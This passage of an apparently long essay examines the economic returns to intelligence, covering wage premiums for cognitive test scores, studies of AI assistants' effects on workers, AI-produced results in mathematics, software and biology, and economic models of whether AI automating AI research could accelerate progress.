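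They consider studies of farmers the most direct evidence, because the researcher can see exactly which new technology arrived. For example, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found in a 1996 study of India's Green Revolution that primary schooling became more profitable when high-yielding seeds spread in the late 1960s, particularly in districts where the seeds raised yields most.

Both studies mostly concern people who adopt techniques that others invented. South Korea grew quickly because it was catching up with richer countries, while the world's stock of knowledge was the same for everyone. The studies therefore support the claim that adaptation is valuable, but provide little evidence on whether ability becomes more useful at the frontier as knowledge accumulates.

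### Lower pay for test scores in America

*The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination* (Castex and Dechter, 2014) compares the wages two groups of Americans earned between the ages of 18 and 28. The first group was about 9,900 people followed from 1980 to 1991, and the second was about 5,900 people followed from 1999 to 2008. Both groups took similar tests, which Castex and Dechter used to calculate scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a measure of verbal and mathematical skill. The table shows how much more people earned per hour for a score one standard deviation higher, with education and experience held fixed.

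| | 1980s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Men, on average | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| Men, on starting work | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Men, after ten years | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Women, on average | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Women, on starting work | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Women, after ten years | 10.6% | 7.9% |

(The averages adjust for people's degrees and the other rows for their years of schooling, so the two sets aren't exactly comparable.)

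At the start of a career, higher ability added about as much to wages in the 2000s as in the 1980s. In the 1980s this gain then grew with experience, especially for men, but in the 2000s it hardly grew. Among people with the same test scores, education added more to wages in the 2000s than in the 1980s. Castex and Dechter show that neither family background nor a different mix of industries explains the change, and the result holds under several checks for errors in the test scores.

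Castex and Dechter explain it with Nelson and Phelps's idea that when technology changes quickly, workers have to keep learning on the job, and more able workers learn faster. They measure the speed of change by how fast the price of equipment of a given quality falls relative to the price of consumer goods. That rate dropped from 5–7% a year in the 1980s and 1990s to about 1% in the 2000s for equipment and software as a whole, and from around 20% to 10% for computers.

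The timing fits, but this is a single comparison between two periods that differed in many other ways. Castex and Dechter offer a second explanation. Employers learn how good a worker is by watching her, so the reward for ability grows over a career. If degrees had become a better guide to ability by the 2000s, employers would have had less to learn, and education should have raised starting wages more than before. It did for women but not for men, for whom the decline in the reward for ability was largest.

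The international figures provide a check on the first explanation. American output per person grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly in the second period than in the first. At 3.3 points of return per point of growth, that slowdown would lower the return to ability by less than two points. The actual fall was 6.3 points for men and 4.6 for women. The calculation is crude because the tests and age groups differ, but it suggests that slower growth explains less than half of the decline, unless output per person badly understates how much the pace of change at work had slowed.

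Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skill Across Cohorts*, offer another explanation. They find that shifts in the distribution of skills that young people bring to the labour market explain the lower return, especially for white men. The average return can fall this way even if employers pay the same wage for each score. Suppose an extra point on the test adds a lot to pay in the middle of the range but little near the top and bottom. If more people then score near the ends, the average return falls. To the extent that this happened in America, the decline isn't evidence that ability became less useful in a slower-changing economy.

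### Reasoning and vocabulary in Sweden

Tests of ability mix at least two things, solving unfamiliar problems and remembering what one has learned. To separate them, Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, matched tax records of later earnings to scores on the military tests that nearly all Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975 took at about 18. For the first ability, the men had to draw correct conclusions from deliberately confusing statements, and for the second they had to identify synonyms. Because the tests stayed the same, scores and earnings are comparable across birth years.

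The table compares men at the 75th and 25th percentiles on one test who had the same score on the other. It shows how much more the higher scorers earned, averaged over the ages of 30 to 55, using the trend lines that Hermo and colleagues fitted. The younger men hadn't reached 55 when the data ended, so part of their figure is a projection.

| | Born in 1962 | Born in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 27% | 22% |
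| Vocabulary | 8% | 5% |
| Reasoning premium divided by vocabulary premium, per percentile | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning premium minus vocabulary premium, per percentile | 0.32 points | 0.31 points |

Reasoning therefore became more valuable relative to vocabulary only as a ratio. Both premiums fell by nearly the same amount, but this was a much larger share of the vocabulary premium, which was smaller. Hermo and colleagues argue that later generations did better on the reasoning test and worse on vocabulary partly because families and schools put more effort into the skill whose relative reward was rising. They attribute 37% of the improvement in reasoning to this, but acknowledge that a model based on the difference between the premiums, rather than their ratio, would probably give another answer.

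The test scores help explain why the pay premium for ability fell. Average reasoning scores rose by 4.4 percentile points while the reasoning premium declined, as expected if good reasoners had become more common. Vocabulary lost value even though scores fell by 2.9 points, which suggests that employers wanted it less. That fits the earlier argument that stored knowledge can substitute for what people remember, though the search engines that make this argument so plausible arrived only after these men had left school.

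### Why the results differ, and what pay leaves out

These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Countries surveyed at about the same time have access to nearly the same stock of knowledge but change at different speeds, so comparing them can show the effect of speed. A comparison between decades also reflects a larger stock of knowledge and a different supply of able people. Economies that change quickly can therefore pay more for ability than slower ones, even while the return to ability falls almost everywhere. Hermo and colleagues cite evidence of falling returns to men's cognitive skills in Norway as well.

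The studies count against the simplest version of the claim that ability becomes more valuable as knowledge accumulates. People knew far more in 2005, yet in ordinary jobs a higher test score raised pay by less than it had in 1985. Nelson and Phelps's theory has moderately good support for the adoption of existing techniques, but weak support as an explanation of why test scores came to add less to pay in the United States.

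Pay leaves out part of the value that Nelson and Phelps had in mind. A wage is a price, so it falls when supply grows, and it reflects only what a worker does for her employer. In their example, the educated farmer who tries a new seed also shows her neighbours that it works, and they pay her nothing for the lesson. If such lessons matter most in times of change, pay understates the value of ability by more in a fast-changing economy than in a slow one.

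The samples also leave out many of the people who decide whether to adopt something new, such as self-employed farmers and the owners of small firms, because Hanushek and colleagues measure only employees' pay. And institutions can flatten pay without making anyone less useful. A brilliant engineer at a state railway may earn the same as her colleagues even if she prevents ten times as many accidents. Across the range of countries in the study, differences in public employment are associated with a 10-point difference in the return to numeracy, almost as large as the difference associated with growth.

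Finally, all three studies estimate an average over ordinary workers. If a few exceptionally able people account for much of scientific progress, a change in their value could be very important but not show up in a wage survey.

### When everyone has an AI assistant

If AI gives weaker workers much of what more capable ones already know, the pay premium for ability could fall even in a fast-changing economy. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides the best-known evidence that AI can share knowledge in this way. It studied about 5,200 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced gained around 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.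 The tool had learned from past conversations, so it was partly passing on the best agents' methods to everyone else.

Other studies find that the gap widens. In a 2024 experiment, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while the others did about 8% worse. They all had access to the same adviser, so the difference probably came from which problems they raised and which suggestions they followed.

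In a study published in *Science* in January 2026, Simone Daniotti and colleagues examined some 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for a larger share of their code, but almost all the gains went to more experienced ones.

(One often-cited result should carry no weight. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI had greatly increased the output of the best scientists at a large company and done little for the weakest. MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.)

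These studies differ in what the worker still had to do. A support agent can often just send the suggested reply, while a shopkeeper has to judge whether the advice suits her shop, and a programmer has to notice when the code is wrong. David Autor and Neil Thompson made a similar distinction in *Expertise* (2025), using four decades of American data on occupations. If automation removes the easier parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so wages rise but fewer people qualify. If it removes the harder parts, more people can do the job and wages fall. Computers took over routine tasks from accounting clerks and inventory clerks, which left accounting clerks with more demanding work and inventory clerks with less demanding work.

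So AI will probably narrow the gap where people can use its answers without checking them, and widen it where they have to choose among the answers or find the mistakes. Most of these studies used systems that are now several generations old. Better systems need less checking, so more tasks may keep moving into the first group, while people use the time saved to try harder work that does need it.

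AI also affects people's ability to learn new techniques, the ability Nelson and Phelps cared about most. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner, and averaged 50% on a later quiz compared with 67% for the rest. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. A single session with so few participants is little evidence about careers, but it suggests that the same tool can help people adapt or let them avoid learning, depending on how they use it.

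In Nelson and Phelps's second model, a faster adopter's advantage depends on g/c, the speed of discovery divided by the speed of adoption. If AI raised the growth of knowledge from 2% to 10% a year and made everyone adopt techniques five times as fast, the faster adopter's gain would still be 9.1%. The ability premium would rise only if AI sped up discovery more than adoption, and it would fall if AI mainly helped people adopt what is already known.

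### Brains and stored knowledge

Human evolution offers a much longer record, although it measures the value of intelligence by how many offspring survive. A modern human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, and a baby's large head makes birth more dangerous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that brains could have kept growing only if each increase brought enough benefit to outweigh these drawbacks. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so Yudkowsky concluded that the return to added intelligence can't have diminished sharply over that range of sizes.

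The argument shows that the benefit of larger brains continued to outweigh the drawbacks, but not that the benefit stayed constant. If cooking and better hunting made food easier to get, larger brains became easier to sustain, and they could have kept growing even as each increase helped less. Part of the benefit may also have come from outwitting other people. In that case, being clever became more valuable as rivals grew cleverer with each generation, as in chess, without becoming any more useful against hunger or cold.

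Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues modelled the cultural brain hypothesis in 2018. According to the hypothesis, useful knowledge makes a larger brain more valuable, because its owner can store and manage more of that knowledge, and larger brains allow the group to accumulate more. On this account, intelligence becomes more valuable as knowledge grows, even if the outside world doesn't change. But the ability that gains value is mostly the ability to learn from others.

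In models from the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that the best kind of learning depends on how fast the environment changes. If it hardly changes over thousands of generations, instinct is enough. If it changes moderately, copying elders works well. If it changes very fast, the elders' knowledge is out of date and individuals have to work things out for themselves. Nelson and Phelps's farmers who wait and copy their neighbours follow the middle strategy.

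Some researchers think the process has since reversed. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls in 2021 and estimated that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested, partly by analogy with ants, that people needed less brain once groups stored knowledge and made decisions collectively. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and very few from the period when the shrinking supposedly began. DeSilva and colleagues have replied that brains did shrink and that only the date and the cause are uncertain. A slightly smaller average brain would still be poor evidence that thinking had become less valuable, because bodies also became smaller in many places after the Ice Age, and brain size correlates only weakly with test scores among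 people alive today (roughly 0.2 to 0.3).

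## What AI has added to research so far

In a few years, AI companies have greatly increased the amount of thinking that money can buy, while the stock of knowledge has barely changed. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the marginal return to intelligence. The experiment is imperfect because the machines have become more capable as well as more numerous, and the companies that sell them report many of the results. If inputs other than intelligence limit research, AI should add most in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, less in software, which needs users, and least in biology, which needs cells and patients.

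### Mathematics

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Some were easy and neglected, and others became central to whole fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them, and in August 2026 his list still had 652 unsolved problems. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, asked him to choose the most difficult and significant ones, and he chose 68.

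In the tests described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each AI model got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI, solved two problems. Two older OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. It solved three more problems, but more thinking of the same quality had rapidly diminishing returns. One of the three was the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about how large the biggest number in such a set must be. The first run had cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. The further attempts cost about $200,000, or $67,000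 per additional solution, although part of that was spent solving the same problems again. Most of the other problems got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and Astra solved none of them.

Better thinking seems to have helped more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The mathematics available to build on had hardly changed in two months, so the difference probably came from a more capable model. Larger budgets may also have contributed, since OpenAI didn't follow Epoch's rules.

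That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI had not made public. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant in 372 groups, or about nine groups for every hundred problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about which computing problems are hard to solve even approximately.

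Nobody has published an independent count of how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledges that those without formal checks may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the first failures. A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and OpenAI also revised 14 more papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, a figure that includes only faults found almost at once. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

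The table puts the release beside earlier claims.

| Date | Claim | Who reported it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ten Erdős problems solved | an OpenAI executive | false: the answers were already in print |
| May 2026 | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture disproved | OpenAI | a later Lean proof confirmed it |
| August 2026 | ten advances on old problems | OpenAI | no peer review when announced |
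| September 2026 | 2 of 68 Erdős problems solved | Epoch | Lean |
| September 2026 | the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, solved | OpenAI | OpenAI's own formal check |
| October 2026 | 372 groups of results | OpenAI | Lean for many; 3 papers withdrawn |

The October 2025 claim was mistaken because the model had only looked answers up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it had found papers Bloom didn't know about, and that he called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Finding those papers was useful, but it didn't show whether the model could solve new problems. Bloom did, however, call the August results "big news".

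OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented those August results as a selection. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Ten successes in twenty attempts would show something very different about the model than ten in two thousand. Epoch's test avoids this problem by counting every failure, and OpenAI's October figure of 4,000 is at least a rough denominator.

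Even when a Lean proof is correct, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and then work out what the proof means and whether it matters. Formalising a proof can also be a huge task. The unit-distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the short version could cite. In Epoch's test, a model that found an argument but couldn't formalise it scored nothing, so the test understates what models can discover.

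If most of these results are correct, they are strong evidence that a shortage of good thinking had been holding mathematics back. Mathematicians had tried some of these problems for decades, and AI solved them without any new instrument or observation. The results are weaker evidence of how valuable the solutions are, because Bloom chose his problems for their mathematical interest and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

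### Software

Software doesn't need a laboratory either, but it needs people who want to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), academic economists outside the AI industry, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no matching increase.

Bottlenecks could easily produce the gap between the first two figures. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Suppose these steps happen one after another and coding used to take about 36% of the time. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by 30%. That speedup uses the 180% figure, which is the top of the range, so coding's real share may have been larger.

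Downloads have not kept up with releases, which suggests that progress is also limited by the time people have to try new programs. If 30% more releases share the same number of downloads, each gets 23% fewer on average. But download counts leave out software that companies write for themselves, and they don't measure how much existing users gain from an improved version. The study therefore shows that much more code has not yet brought a similar increase in software that new users want, but it doesn't show that the extra code is worthless.

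Noah Smith describes a similar gap for the whole economy in Noahpinion. He thinks AI is already better than people at much of the thinking they do, yet he sees no significant disruption to employment and calls productivity growth fairly robust but not amazing. It may be too early to see larger effects, since companies took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors.

### Biology

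In biology, the best controlled evidence comes from Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted standard virology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it.

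That difference could easily be due to chance. Only about nine people finished in total, so the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

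The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by early October 2026. It also tested novices, who may fail because they handle a pipette badly or can't tell that a culture looks wrong. An experienced biologist has those skills and might gain more from the same advice, or might need it less. The trial does show that a model's knowledge of biology doesn't automatically lead to successful lab work.

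Clinical trials test whether AI helps experts choose better drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counts the results published by companies that rely on AI. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with the usual 40–65%. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate.

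A plausible reason is that chemists have plenty of data on what makes a molecule safe and easy for the body to absorb. Whether blocking a particular protein will cure a disease depends on human biology that nobody has yet observed, so a well-designed molecule can still be aimed at the wrong target. But with only ten drugs in the second phase, the real success rate there could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Companies also choose which drugs to test, and some of the drugs they call AI-discovered relied on AI for only part of the work.

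Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the clearest cases, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing took only about 18 months. The first results on whether it worked came nearly four years later, so patients would still have waited most of that time even if AI had chosen the molecule instantly. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in 12 weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. The company ran the trial itself, and a larger one has to confirm the result.

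### When AI improves AI

In all these cases, people supply the AI and then see how much it helps. AI research is different because better AI also increases the supply of researchers. AI progress might therefore accelerate even though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The idea production function gives the condition for this. It needs the exponent λ again, which allows for duplicated work:

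dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ

Let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, C. Research input is then R = C·A, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ).

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ·C^λ·A^(λ−(1−φ)). If λ is greater than 1 − φ, the return to added research outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The exponent is then positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps increasing.

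The table shows how long each doubling of A takes compared with the last, with λ set to 1.

| 1 − φ | Fixed number of researchers | Number of researchers proportional to A |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (the American economy) | 8.6 times as long | 4.3 times as long |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 (transistors per chip) | 1.15 | 0.57 |

In the last two rows, the doublings shorten so quickly that A would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing outside the model stopped it. Ord shows that accelerating growth doesn't have to reach infinity. For example, if each AI researcher's contribution rises only with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, growth speeds up forever but A stays finite at every date.

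He points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers in it become more numerous but no more able. The equation is a lower bound in one respect, since AI could also make its successors more able whenever that worked better than making more copies.

### Estimates for AI software

The return to research is λ divided by 1 − φ, and it must exceed 1 for fully automated research to accelerate. Estimates for software fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimate a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For AI software, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central value of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

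*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, estimates the return from two growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. The computing needed to train an AI model of a given quality has fallen by about two-thirds each year, which means efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1, which is the threshold.

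But AI does only part of the research today. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers: the return to research, the gain in AI capability from more efficient software, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% to reach the threshold.

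The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model of 2026, scores 16 points more than the model the company released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no measurable benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have required a gain of almost tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

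The strength of this conclusion depends on how fast efficiency actually grows. The table uses other published estimates of this rate, listed in the paper, and keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

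At the highest estimate, the engineers' 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. Research effort may also have more than tripled since companies started running AI researchers in large numbers, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

Spending offers a partial check. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as having 15–30% more AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half, and possibly all, of the budget. Companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

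Feedback also matters below the threshold. At 9% per point, the three numbers multiply to a little under 0.6. Each 1% of progress from more staff or chips leads to almost 0.6% more, which leads to another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the product rose to 0.9, the total would be 10%. Progress could therefore speed up a lot without becoming self-sustaining.

The calculation also assumes that more efficient software can fully replace extra computing power in training. There is evidence that many improvements mainly help very large training runs. In the extreme case, better software stops helping once the available chips become the limit, and capability stalls until companies build more. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Either limit could end an acceleration soon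 after it began.

Two of the study's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a piece for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

### The laboratories' own measures

Almost all figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies doing that research, and outsiders can't check most of them. Besides the fourfold gain its engineers reported, Anthropic says each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and reported that its newest model in April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

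OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's daily AI use rising from close to zero in February to about $600 by late August, which would be roughly $150,000 over a working year. This is better evidence than lines of code, because OpenAI could have used that computing power for something else. But it only shows what OpenAI expects to gain, and a company may also spend heavily to learn what its new tools can do.

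People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are particularly unreliable. In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Current tools are much better, and technical workers surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They may be right that AI helps them, but the trial is a reason to distrust the size of the gains they reported.

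Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research, just as the increase in coding activity overstates the increase in software releases. No company has published the most useful figure, which would be how much more research the same staff and chips produce with a model one point better.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a stronger claim than that progress will accelerate for a few years. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, and then becomes infinite.

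He is right that the evidence doesn't support anything so extreme. But the weaker claim, that automated research would speed up for a while, isn't extraordinary. It requires only a return to research somewhat above 1, which is within the range of current estimates.

Thorstad next argues that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He adds that even a slow fall in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the number of AI researchers also compounds. After ten doublings of A, there are 1,024 times as many. If 1 − φ is 0.2, as for chips, the next doubling needs only four times as much research as the first, so progress speeds up. If 1 − φ is 3.1, it needs about two billion times as much,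 so progress slows drastically. The objection therefore holds only if research productivity falls quickly enough.

His third and fourth objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. Research can't accelerate without limit if some steps can't be sped up, but if those steps take only a tenth of the total time, a decade of AI research could still fit into a year. Physical limits guarantee that growth will eventually end, though for computing that may be far off.

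Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. If intelligence grows that slowly, he argues, an intelligence explosion would require unimaginable growth in computing power. But the improvement may look linear only because of the units chosen. Chess ratings, for example, use a logarithmic scale. The three-number test avoids this problem because the units of capability cancel out when the numbers are multiplied. The ECI also rises linearly when computing power grows exponentially, but progress would still accelerate if each point raised research productivity by more than 15%.

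Thorstad is more persuasive when he answers a popular argument on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a small advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in what someone designs, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing machines. The return at one moment is weak evidence of the return many improvements later. For the same reason, the 9% estimate can't show that the feedback will stay weak. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to have risen already, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.
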